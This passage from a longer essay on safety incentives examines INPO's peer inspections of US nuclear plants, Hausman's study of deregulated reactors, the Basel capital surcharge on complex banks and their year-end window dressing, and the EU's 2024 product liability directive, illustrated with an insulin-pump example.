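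A light in the control room had misled the operators. It showed that the control system had signaled the valve to close, not whether the valve had closed. The plant's owner had installed the light to improve observability after the valve stuck open a year earlier. The operators might still have worked out what was happening from other instruments, but nobody had specifically trained them in the dangers of coolant that is close to boiling.

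A relief valve had already stuck open in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor, like Three Mile Island's, was made by Babcock & Wilcox. Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, recalls in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the event began almost exactly like the later accident. His crew recognised the leak and stopped it before it damaged the core.

In its October report to the White House, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that Babcock & Wilcox and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had disregarded several warnings that operators needed clear instructions for such an accident. Both organisations could have acted on what happened at Davis-Besse, but the operators at Three Mile Island never benefited from it.

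### Inspections, grades and shared reports

The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979. Every company responsible for running a US commercial nuclear plant has belonged to it continuously, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). In 2007, INPO had about 360 staff and a budget of $81.6 million, most of it from members' dues. It was the same size in January 2026, with 300 employees and about 60 people on loan from the industry, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026).

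About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people examines each plant's operations, maintenance, engineering, training, chemistry and radiation protection. The team watches control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. It includes engineers from other companies, who take ideas back to their own companies.

The team gives the plant a written report and a grade from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced safety margin). In 1983, INPO began giving chief executives an overall assessment of each plant. The team delivers the grade privately to the chief executive, often with impressions that it could not fully document. INPO's grade uses judgement to put a number on care, which the employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model could not measure.

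Members also report equipment failures and other events to INPO, which analyses the reports and shares them with other members. When an event is serious enough, INPO recommends that every plant make changes, and its inspectors later check whether they have. With such a system, the operators at Three Mile Island might have learned the lesson of 1977 before their own accident.

If a plant persistently falls short, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the owner's chief executive and then, if necessary, to the owner's board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the owner's membership, which would make it hard for the owner to get insurance. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to do this.

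### How insurers use INPO's findings

INPO's members let Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer the industry owns collectively, read INPO's reports and look for anything that affects whether it can insure the members. A plant owner can't easily switch insurers, because NEIL underwrites essentially all property insurance for American nuclear utilities, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020). *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that insurers also refer to INPO's recommended practices when they set premiums.

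INPO does not describe a scale for converting grades into premiums. Liability insurers, who cover harm to outsiders, did have a scale, based on their own safety score. When the required private cover was $160 million, they charged an average of about $800,000 a year per reactor, with a discount of up to 20% for a good score or a surcharge of up to 30% for a bad one. A reactor with the worst score therefore paid about $400,000 a year more than one with the best, a small sum for a nuclear plant. The threat of losing cover altogether is probably a stronger incentive than the premium.

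### Why an owner pays to police its rivals

INPO's founders feared that an accident at any one plant could close all of them. Federal law also makes the owners insure each other. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each site carried $375 million of private liability insurance in 2010. If an accident cost more than that, every owner in the country had to contribute up to about $112 million for each of its reactors (Hausman, 2013, *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*).

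A company that owned ten of the 104 reactors then operating could owe $1.12 billion in contributions after a severe accident at another company's plant. If the public reaction then kept its own reactors shut for a year, the company would also lose their profits. Hausman cites running costs of 2.17 cents per kilowatt-hour for nuclear plants and 4.05 cents for fossil-fuel steam plants. If the fossil plants set the market price, an average reactor earned about $137 million a year above its running costs, or $374,000 a day. Closing ten reactors for a year would cost nearly $1.4 billion, bringing the company's total loss to about $2.5 billion.

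If each of the other 94 reactors has a one-in-10,000 chance of such an accident each year, and INPO halves that chance, the company saves an expected $12 million a year. If INPO's 2007 budget were divided equally among reactors, the company's share would be about $8 million. With these invented probabilities, membership saves the company more than it costs, even if it does nothing for the company's own plants.

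The company would do better still if everyone else paid while it stayed out, but the threat to its insurance discourages this. Devanney, a blogger who favours nuclear power, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He calls the owners' shared liability a "suicide pact" and writes that they recognised it only "belatedly", after Three Mile Island. The incentive had existed earlier, but it had little effect while owners thought a severe accident too unlikely to worry about.

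Executives credit personal attention more than money. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), Michael Morris, chairman of the utility American Electric Power, says he always knew what was happening at his company's Cook nuclear plant but knew less about one of its other power stations. This suggests that INPO had brought safety information to someone with the authority to spend money on safety.

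### The record since the early 1980s

In the early 1980s, a typical American nuclear plant had six automatic shutdowns a year and a capacity factor of 63%, meaning it produced 63% of what it could have by running at full power all year. By 2007, most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year, and the median capacity factor was above 91%. INPO also reports that workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen to a seventh of their 1980s levels. More serious events were also uncommon, with an average of one fire per reactor every 14 years in Hausman's data for 1996 to 2009.

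Other changes could explain much of this improvement. The NRC tightened its requirements after the accident, and regulation had already grown stricter during the 1970s. In *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, Benson (2022) found that reactors with longer licensing reviews had fewer reportable safety events. This supports the regulatory explanation, though the length of a review is only an indirect measure of how much safer it made the plant.

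The reactors' age probably mattered as well. About half the reactors that Hausman studied entered commercial service in 1979 or later, so in the early 1980s many crews were still learning to run new equipment. Some poor performers later closed and dropped out of the averages. Ageing parts, however, would have made performance worse over time.

*Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) found that American plants were also substantially more reliable than those in other highly developed economies, including countries that opened their electricity markets earlier and more fully. INPO and the NRC are both possible explanations. Because every American operator joined INPO, there is no domestic comparison group to separate their effects.

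INPO would need to have caused only a small part of the improvement to justify its dues. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, raising the capacity factor from 63% to 91% adds about 2.45 million megawatt-hours a year, worth about $46 million at the profit margin above. If INPO caused 2% of that gain, the added profit would cover the reactor's equal share of the 2007 budget, about $785,000. Camacho mentions a 1998 MIT modelling study which found that INPO's safety work reduced unexpected shutdowns and increased output. Modelling can help explain how INPO might have these effects, but it can't replace the missing comparison group.

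### Hausman's comparison of sold and unsold reactors

Electricity deregulation provides a better test of profit incentives. From the late 1990s, many American states opened electricity generation to competition, and about half the country's reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make money, while others expected them to manage the plants better.

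*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change at reactors that stayed under price regulation. This comparison removes the effect of nationwide trends, such as tighter rules, that affected both groups. State politics largely decided which reactors changed owners and when, and Hausman knew of no case in which a poor safety record had played a part.

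The estimates below come from the 2013 version of the research, which covers 103 reactors and uses five measures. Initiating events are emergency shutdowns and other unplanned changes in power. Escalated enforcement means the NRC formally cited, fined or issued orders to a plant. The last column gives the estimated change per unit of electricity generated, since a reactor that runs longer has more time for something to go wrong.

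| Measure | Change after sale | Change for a given output |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Escalated enforcement | −35% | −42% |
| Workers' total radiation dose | −25% | −93% |
| Average dose per worker | −18% | −69% |

None of the changes in the middle column is statistically significant at the 5% level. The margin of error for initiating events runs from a fall of about 36% to a rise of 6%, so the data rule out a large increase. A 25% increase in fires remains possible. When adjusted for output, the falls in initiating events and enforcement become significant. The radiation figures in the last column are too imprecise to mean much.

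Before the sales, the reactors that changed hands did not differ significantly from the others in safety. But their capacity factor averaged 70%, compared with 82% for the others, mainly because of long closures at a few plants. Their enforcement record had also been getting worse, so some of the improvement may have been a recovery that would have happened without the sales. On the other hand, INPO may have spread the new owners' methods to the comparison group, which would make the measured benefit smaller than the real one.

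The results for the three types of event held up when Hausman left out any single plant, any single year, or the company that had acquired the most reactors. In a later replication, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as problems with the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on initiating events. The effect was not statistically significant without 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied in *Comment*.

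The evidence for the increase in output is stronger. Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, attribute a rise of ten percentage points in operating efficiency to the same change of ownership. Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, confirmed the gain with more years of data. The new owners evidently got more electricity from their reactors without making everyday safety noticeably worse, though it is less certain that they improved it.

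### What an idle reactor costs

A nuclear plant is expensive to build but cheap to run, so a competitive owner loses about $374,000 of operating profit for each day its reactor is idle. That is almost as much as the yearly difference between the best and worst liability premiums. In a random sample of 20 initiating events, Hausman found that output stayed below half of capacity for four days on average. At that rate, one event costs about $1.5 million in lost profit, before repairs. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

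A price-regulated utility also had to replace the electricity lost in a shutdown, usually from a costlier plant, but it could often pass the extra cost on to its customers. Suppose better maintenance costs $2 million a year and prevents one $10 million shutdown every two years. A competitive owner saves $5 million a year in shutdown costs, so it pays for the maintenance. A utility that passes on 80% of its shutdown costs saves only $1 million a year, so it has no financial reason to do the maintenance unless it can pass on that cost too. Regulators often allowed this, so Hausman could not predict from theory alone which type of owner would be safer.

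According to Hausman, one of the larger new owners flew a specialist and his equipment between reactors on the company jet to fix an electrical generator. An owner does that to restore output. It makes the plant safer only if the repairs also prevent accidents, as repairs to many pumps and valves do. Site security and spent fuel storage, however, could deteriorate without reducing output, unless the NRC noticed and closed the plant.

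Owners also don't bear the full cost of a catastrophe. In 2010, private insurance and owners' contributions for all 104 reactors came to about $12 billion. If an accident did $100 billion of harm to outsiders, the industry would pay about 12% of that. The owner responsible would lose the damaged reactor, but would contribute only $112 million for each reactor it owned. Hausman (2014), in a summary for general readers, therefore calls strict safety regulation "clearly always needed" and warns that her result might not hold if regulation weakened. An owner about to close a plant also has less reason to repair it, because the plant will soon stop earning money.

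The statistics also cannot show whether the sales changed the risk of a severe accident. If that risk were one in 10,000 per reactor per year, the chance of no severe accident at any of the 103 reactors from 1996 to 2009 would be 87%. At twice that risk, it would still be 75%.

### Corrosion at Davis-Besse

Expensive downtime also gives an owner a reason not to shut down the reactor for inspection. At the average profit margin, a three-week closure costs nearly $8 million, and the owner gains little if the inspectors find nothing.

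The best-known example is again Davis-Besse, the plant where a valve stuck in 1977. The NRC wanted the reactor's lid inspected by the end of 2001 but let the owner wait until February 2002. Workers then discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the coolant. The reactor stayed shut for two years, which would cost the owner of an average reactor about $270 million in lost profit. The owner therefore had a strong financial reason to find the corrosion early, but like Boeing's managers, it underestimated the danger.

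INPO had been inspecting plants for two decades by then, and neither its visits nor the NRC's had prevented the damage. INPO called the event a "defining moment". It recommended that every plant discuss the case with its managers, assess its own attitude to safety and investigate abnormal readings that nobody could readily explain. Its teams reviewed what each plant did. In 2003 it began special visits to examine corrosion from boric acid, and by 2007 it reported that plants were finding deterioration before leaks occurred. This is INPO's judgement of its own remedy, but the remedy did reach the whole industry, unlike the lesson of 1977.

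### The argument over secrecy

INPO and its members keep inspection reports and grades confidential and try to keep INPO's documents out of lawsuits. People who live near a plant can't find out whether its grade was a 1 or a 4, and outside researchers can't test whether the grades predict accidents. INPO does publish general accounts, including the industry's part of NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, published in May 2026. *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics*, Cooper's critical review of the industry, lists the failure of voluntary self-regulation among the problems that post-accident investigations have found.

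The usual defence of confidentiality is that people speak more openly in private. Claims Journal attributes INPO's success to harsh but confidential criticism and the involvement of chief executives, not to public embarrassment. The "liars' club" is an example of what can happen otherwise. INPO also encourages plants to show their results to the NRC, and its policy requires it to ensure that legally reportable defects reach the regulator.

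These arrangements help the NRC more than the public, so they are reassuring only if the NRC does its own checking. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has also defended plans for fewer NRC inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If the NRC inspects less because of INPO's work, the case for keeping INPO's findings secret weakens.

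### Newcomers and imitators

INPO's influence over the industry is also under strain because several start-ups developing new reactors have hesitated to join. According to Camacho, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme belonged to INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers in April 2026. Another, Oklo, hoped to join that year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not yet decided how to oversee very small reactors.

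The start-ups' hesitation to join INPO is understandable. INPO built its methods around large conventional reactors, and a company with only designs has no output to protect and less to lose from an industry-wide closure than the owner of ten reactors. Established owners therefore have more reason to want the start-ups in INPO than the start-ups have to join. Insurers may change this when the start-ups need cover for working plants.

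Other industries have considered copying INPO. In 2010, the year of BP's spill in the Gulf of Mexico, Claims Journal discussed it as a model for oil companies. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw on industry bodies in nuclear power and aviation. They argue that voluntary schemes can help govern advanced AI because developers have expertise and resources to contribute, and they ask how such schemes could reduce risks without overburdening companies. Reddy, in a blog post on AI liability, emphasises the shared payments under the Price-Anderson Act, which gave every reactor owner a stake in the others' safety.

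## The capital surcharge on complex banks

The owners of American nuclear plants share the cost of a severe accident, so each has a reason to care how the others run theirs. Large banks had no comparable arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis, and taxpayers paid to rescue many of them. Regulators have since made the world's most important banks fund themselves with more of their shareholders' money, and the amount depends partly on how complex each bank is.

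### Why regulators charge for complexity

A court can take years to wind up an ordinary company, but a bank's customers need their money every day. Officials closing a large bank must find out within days which parts are solvent, who owes what to whom, and which country's courts control each part. Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that failed in September 2008, had nearly 3,000 legal entities in about 50 countries. If officials can't understand such a structure in time, they must either let the bank collapse in disorder or rescue it with public money.

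Outsiders bear losses in both cases. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international banking standards. Its *Global systemically important banks* argues that a bank pursuing its own profit ignores the harm its failure would do to others, and that expecting a rescue may encourage it to take more risk. In the investment condition, complexity raises the total loss, and the expected rescue lowers the bank's share of it.

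The surcharge requires a bank to have more capital, the money that its shareholders have at stake. A bank that has borrowed €95 to buy €100 of assets can lose €5 before its lenders lose anything. With €7 of capital it could lose €7, so it would be less likely to fail, and its shareholders would bear more of the loss if it did. The size of the surcharge depends on how much damage the bank's failure would do to the world economy, regardless of how likely that failure is.

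### How the score works

The Basel Committee scores each bank in five equally weighted categories: size, cross-border activity, links with other financial institutions, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, and complexity. The complexity category has three equally weighted indicators.

- Over-the-counter derivatives are contracts that two parties negotiate privately, with payments that depend on something like an interest rate. The indicator counts their notional amount, the face value used to calculate the payments, which is usually far more than either side could lose.
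- Level 3 assets are holdings that have no observable market price, so the bank values them using its own estimates.
- Trading and available-for-sale securities are those the bank may sell before they mature.

For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for a sample of large banks and multiplies by 10,000. A bank with 3% of the sample's Level 3 assets scores 300 on that indicator. The complexity score is the average of the three indicator scores, and the overall score is the average of the five category scores, so each complexity indicator counts for one-fifteenth of the overall score.

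A bank that scores 130 or more joins the list of global systemically important banks. Its score determines its surcharge, a percentage of its risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for how risky each one is). The score ranges come from the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, and the number of banks in each range comes from the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026).

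| Score | Surcharge | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |

Regulators try to keep the top range empty to deter further growth. Only two banks moved between surcharge levels in 2026. BNP Paribas's surcharge will rise from 1.5% to 2% from January 2028, while that of the Japanese bank MUFG falls from 1.5% to 1% (Gandel, 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*). Complexity had a larger effect on changes in scores than any other category, as it had in the *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the international body that publishes the list.

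### A bank just above a threshold

Suppose a bank has a score of 232 and risk-weighted assets of €600 billion. Lowering its score to 229 would cut its surcharge from 1.5% to 1%, so it would need €3 billion less capital. If capital costs the bank six cents more per euro each year than debt does, it would save €180 million a year.

The bank has to lower a single complexity indicator by 45 points, or 0.45% of the sample's total, to take three points off its score. The table uses totals for the end of 2024 and ignores the slight effect of the bank's own cut on them.

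| Indicator | Total for all banks in the sample | Cut that lowers the score by three points |
|---|---|---|
| Over-the-counter derivatives (notional) | €716 trillion | €3.2 trillion |
| Level 3 assets | €756 billion | €3.4 billion |
| Trading and available-for-sale securities | €4.4 trillion | €20 billion |

If the Level 3 assets earn 4% a year more than it costs to fund them, selling €3.4 billion of them would cost the bank €136 million a year in profit. The surcharge would then have worked as regulators intended, because the bank would still come out €44 million ahead and would be easier to value in a crisis.

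A bank with a score of 280 has much less reason to simplify. Its surcharge would not fall until its score had dropped by 51 points. That would mean selling about €58 billion of Level 3 assets, probably far more than it owns.

The score is also relative, so a bank gains from simplifying only if it simplifies more than its rivals do. If every bank in the sample halved its Level 3 assets, each bank's share and surcharge would stay the same, although the whole system would have become easier to understand.

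None of the three indicators counts legal entities or the links between them. If a bank merged 1,000 subsidiaries into 100 and kept the same assets and contracts, its score would not change.

### Living wills and risk data

Regulators deal with legal structure mainly through resolution plans, often called living wills, in which a bank explains how officials could close it without a public rescue. In April 2016 the US Federal Reserve and Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation rejected the plans of five large banks. That December they found that Wells Fargo had not corrected its plan, so they barred it from setting up international bank entities or acquiring non-bank subsidiaries. They accepted its revised plan in April 2017. The penalty resembled Google's release freeze, because the bank could not expand in certain ways until it had done the neglected work.

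The economists Linda Goldberg and April Meehl reported in 2020 that large American banking groups had fewer legal entities than before the crisis, though they remained complex in other ways. Living wills probably contributed to the decline, but banks also sold businesses for other reasons. Having fewer entities does not always make a bank easier to close, because a subsidiary with its own capital, staff and computer systems can keep running while officials shut down the rest, much like the modules that Perrow recommended.

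The Basel Committee's principles on risk data, published in 2013, concern observability. During the financial crisis, many banks could not quickly add up how much they would lose if a particular company failed, because each division kept its own records. The principles require a bank to produce such totals accurately and quickly, even in a crisis. The largest banks were supposed to comply by 2016, but in 2023 the Committee judged that only two of 31 complied fully. The surcharge formula gives them no incentive to comply, since better records don't lower a bank's score.

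### What banks do at the end of December

The score depends mostly on a bank's balance sheet on a single day, usually 31 December. A bank can therefore lower its score by cutting its positions in late December and then rebuild them in January, a practice known as window dressing.

Suppose the €20 billion of securities in the example earn 1% a year more than they cost to fund. Selling them for good would cost the bank €200 million a year in profit, more than the €180 million it would save. Selling them for one week would cost about €4 million. The bank therefore has a strong reason to sell the securities for a week so that it looks simpler, but no reason to sell them for good.

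Several studies have found this behaviour. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, attribute about half of the usual year-end fall in over-the-counter derivatives to the surcharge rules. This effect is 3% to 5% of the world total. Five percent of the total at the end of 2022 would be about €30 trillion in notional amount.

Their data cover 70 of the largest banks in 16 jurisdictions, which account for 97% of the world's over-the-counter derivatives. The quarterly figures run from 2010 to 2022, so they show how banks behaved before and after surcharges began in 2016. The researchers used a difference-in-differences method, the same kind of comparison that Hausman made between sold and unsold reactors. This comparison gives stronger evidence than a year-end dip alone, because banks have other reasons to shrink in December, such as making their annual accounts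 look better. Such reasons may explain the other half of the dip.

Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik concluded in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?* that important banks in the European Union shrank enough at year-end to lower their surcharges or stay off the list. They especially reduced what they lent to and borrowed from other financial institutions. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2019) found in *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest* that reductions were larger at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust and at banks with more to gain. A general December slowdown would not easily explain the larger cuts at banks with more to gain.

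The Financial Services Forum, the trade association of the largest American banks, disputes that its members do the same. Its *GSIB scores and window dressing* argues that US data from 2018 to 2023 contain no clear and compelling evidence of systematic window dressing, and that other economic forces may affect all banks at once. The association has an interest in that conclusion, and its data begin after the surcharges did, so they allow no comparison with earlier years. Still, the European findings don't establish whether American banks window-dress.

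Window dressing also harms banks that don't take part. Suppose a bank holds 3% of all derivatives, and its rivals cut theirs by 5% in the last week of December. The bank's share rises to about 3.15%, which adds one point to its overall score. A bank close to a threshold could face a higher surcharge because its rivals disguised their positions.

### Whether banks became simpler

The Basel Committee's yearly totals give a rough picture of lasting change.

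| Total for the sample | End of 2013 | End of 2017 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-the-counter derivatives (notional) | €640 trillion | €503 trillion | €716 trillion |
| Level 3 assets | €595 billion | €387 billion | €756 billion |
| Trading and available-for-sale securities | €3.3 trillion | €3.3 trillion | €4.4 trillion |
| Total exposures (the measure of size) | €66 trillion | €73 trillion | €112 trillion |

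Large banks' derivatives and Level 3 assets fell while regulators were phasing in the surcharge, then rose above their 2013 levels. The banks' total exposures grew faster, however. Relative to total exposures, derivatives were 34% lower in 2024 than in 2013, Level 3 assets 25% lower, and trading securities 21% lower.

It is hard to say how much of this relative decline the surcharge caused. Other new rules made derivatives more expensive over the same period, and there is no group of similar banks without a surcharge to compare with. The sample of banks changes from year to year, and the totals have included banks' insurance businesses since the end-2021 assessment. All the figures are for year-end, so window dressing lowers them.

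### Averaging over the year

The obvious remedy is to score banks on their average positions over the year. According to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*, the Basel Committee has consulted on averaging month-end, quarter-end or daily figures, and prefers daily ones. The example shows why. If the bank sells its €20 billion of securities for one week around each reporting date, it loses the following profit:

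| How the regulator measures | Lost profit in a year | Saving from the lower surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end only | €4 million | €180 million |
| Average of four quarter-ends | €15 million | €180 million |
| Average of twelve month-ends | €46 million | €180 million |
| Average of every day | €200 million | €180 million |

Window dressing remains very profitable with quarterly and monthly averages. With daily averages, appearing simpler costs the bank as much as becoming simpler. In this case the bank would do neither and would pay the higher surcharge, which at least matches its real positions. Daily averaging requires more reporting, but a bank that can't total its own derivatives each day has the kind of problem that the risk-data principles were meant to solve.

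Averaging makes the measurement more accurate, but the regulator may still be measuring the wrong thing. A bank can lower its notional amount by canceling derivatives that offset one another. This helps officials if it leaves them fewer contracts to untangle, but it helps much less if the remaining contracts are spread across hundreds of subsidiaries. Software companies have a similar problem when they set reliability targets loosely, because a team can meet its target without making the service more reliable.

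### Haldane's case for simple rules

Andrew Haldane, then responsible for financial stability at the Bank of England, argued in 2012 that regulators should not respond to complexity with complex rules. In *The Dog and the Frisbee*, a speech he wrote with Vasileios Madouros, he noted that the Basel agreement on bank capital had grown from 30 pages in 1988 to 616 in its third version. Each added detail gives a bank's specialists another quantity to adjust and makes it harder for supervisors to tell whether the bank has become safer or merely changed its numbers.

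He and Madouros also compared about 100 large banks at the end of 2006. A simple ratio of capital to total assets was better at identifying the banks that later failed than the official ratio, which weights assets by risk. But the comparison covered only one crisis, and few regulators outside North America then limited the simple ratio, so most banks had little reason to manipulate it. The simple ratio might have predicted failures less well if it had been the main rule. It would also require a bank to hold as much capital against a government bond as against a Level 3 asset that nobody else can value.

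The Basel Committee argues that its many indicators are harder to distort than a few would be, and describes the method as relatively simple. The year-end studies partly support Haldane, since banks found several figures they could lower together. His argument for using fewer indicators is less persuasive, because banks could window-dress a single year-end ratio just as easily. Measuring every day would probably prevent more window dressing than cutting the number of indicators.

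### The American surcharge and the revisions of 2026

The United States calculates two scores for each of its most important banks and applies whichever gives the higher surcharge. The Financial Services Forum's *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* explains the difference. Method 1 is essentially the Basel method. Method 2 replaces the category for services that others would find hard to take over with a measure of short-term wholesale funding, which is money borrowed briefly from large investors, who may withdraw it in a panic. Method 2 also divides most of a bank's figures by fixed totals from 2012 and 2013 and doubles the resulting scores.

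Fixed totals remove one weakness of the Basel score, because banks that simplify together all lower their scores. But a bank's score then rises every year even if the bank merely grows with the economy. If prices and output grow by 50% and the bank keeps pace, its score rises by 50%, although it is no more important relative to the economy. This is the industry's strongest objection. Banks also complain that post-crisis capital rules are generally excessive and restrict lending. According to *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026), six American banks now face higher surcharges at home than under the Basel method.

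In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed to revise Method 2. According to PolicyRisk, the proposal would divide the fixed coefficients by 1.2 and then adjust them each year for growth in the American economy, using a three-year average. This would address the objection about growth and still reward banks that simplify together. The proposal would also average some indicators that the Fed now measures on a single date.

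It would also narrow the score bands, so the surcharge would change in smaller steps. A bank just above a threshold would then save less by dropping below it, which would weaken the motive for window dressing. A bank in the middle of one of today's wide bands would need to simplify less to earn a reduction.

These improvements come with a general reduction in the surcharge. Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* projects that the average surcharge for the largest American banks will fall from 2.7% to 2.3%. Schroeder (2026), in *US regulators soften bank capital rules, freeing billions for lending and buybacks*, reported that Michael Barr, who previously led bank supervision at the Fed, called the changes "unnecessary and unwise" and estimated that the eight banks would save around $60 billion in capital. Regulators could have narrowed the bands and averaged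 the indicators without lowering the overall level.

Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that the Fed expected to finalise the surcharge and the wider capital rules soon, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Some large banks still wanted changes to the treatment of short-term funding, which they said unfairly penalises diversified banks with large deposits. But Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reported that bankers and lawyers no longer expected major changes to the text.

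The campaign group Better Markets has sued over the pending capital rules, accusing Bowman of secretly meeting the heads of Wall Street firms to manipulate the rules. The Fed and Bowman have asked the court to dismiss the case as premature because the rules are not yet final, according to Perera (2026), in *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*.

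## The EU product liability rule for complex products

Liability law, like the capital surcharge, can make a company bear more of the loss. The surcharge makes bank shareholders put up more money before anything goes wrong, while liability law works after an accident, when a court orders a company to pay for the harm. The court needs to know what went wrong, but the maker of a complex product often holds all the records.

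The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* is meant to make such cases easier to win. It replaces a directive from 1985 and applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. The maker of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes, even if the maker's engineers were careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

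The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. Its explanatory recitals include AI systems and treat their developers as manufacturers. A company that designs a product able to learn unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. Warnings don't excuse an otherwise defective product, so a manufacturer gains more from removing a hazard than from describing it in the manual.

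### When a court must presume a defect

Under both the 1985 directive and the new one, an injured person has to prove that she suffered damage, that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The new directive also lets her ask the court to make the manufacturer disclose relevant evidence, once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets.

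The court must presume that the product was defective if

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the relevant evidence,
- she shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered, or
- she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances, as when a glass bottle explodes.

Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.

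A further presumption is meant for complex products. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if, despite the manufacturer's disclosure,

- she faces excessive difficulties in proving them, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and
- she shows that the defect, the causal link or both are likely.

The court considers all the circumstances of the case. According to the recitals of the EU directive, the claimant has to argue that the difficulties are excessive but doesn't have to prove it, and in a case about AI she doesn't have to explain how the system works. "Likely" is also a lower standard of proof than the high probability that national courts often require.

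The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with evidence that something else caused the injury. It can also dispute that the difficulties are excessive. It escapes liability altogether if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This "development risk" defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible, not on what the manufacturer knew, so a manufacturer can't qualify for it by avoiding unwelcome research.

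### An insulin pump with and without logs

Suppose an insulin pump uses machine learning to choose each dose. A user's blood sugar drops too low, and she falls and breaks her hip, at a cost of €100,000. Either the software gave her too much insulin, or she ordered an extra dose by hand and forgot about it.

If the pump logged every dose, who or what ordered it, and the blood-sugar reading at the time, the manufacturer can disclose the log. If the log shows that she ordered the extra dose, the manufacturer has a good defence, unless a safe pump would have blocked a dose that large. If it shows that the software misread her blood sugar, she can prove the defect without a presumption.

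If there is no log, the manufacturer can disclose its design documents, but these don't show what the pump did that night. The claimant's expert testifies that a software fault is the likely cause, since other users have had similar overdoses. If the court agrees, and also finds it excessively difficult for her to reconstruct the software's decisions, it must presume the defect and the causal link. The manufacturer then has little evidence to rebut these presumptions. If the law required the pump to keep a log, the lack of one would be enough for the court to presume a defect.

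Suppose that 100 users a year bring similar claims for €100,000 each, and that accurate logs would always reveal the cause. The table uses invented success rates to show what the manufacturer would pay.

| Injuries that the software caused | No logs, 20% of claimants win | No logs, 60% of claimants win | Accurate logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | €2 million | €6 million | €4 million |
| 80 of 100 | €2 million | €6 million | €8 million |

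The 20% column might represent a law that leaves claimants to prove everything themselves. Under such a law, both manufacturers would pay less if they kept no logs. If presumptions raise claimants' success rate to 60%, keeping logs saves the maker of the safer pump €2 million a year but costs the maker of the more dangerous one an extra €2 million.

The second manufacturer may still gain if its engineers use the logs to repair the pump. If they fix half the software faults, they prevent 40 of the injuries. Of the remaining 60 claims, 40 succeed, and the manufacturer pays €4 million, which is €2 million less than without logs. At the 20% success rate, it would have done better to record nothing, despite the repairs.

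### Why a manufacturer might still avoid records

Disclosure covers only evidence that the manufacturer has. A company that expects logs to show many defects might therefore choose not to keep logs, unless another law requires it to. The presumption for complex products makes that choice riskier but doesn't rule it out, because the claimant still has to show that a defect is likely.

Employees may also become more reluctant to put concerns in writing. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that courts in many EU countries can order companies to hand over communications with their in-house lawyers. A memo showing that managers knew of a danger could help prove the defect and support a separate negligence claim under national law, although it wouldn't add to the company's liability under the Directive, which doesn't depend on fault. Boeing's emails and minutes show how much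 investigators could lose if staff stopped writing down such concerns.

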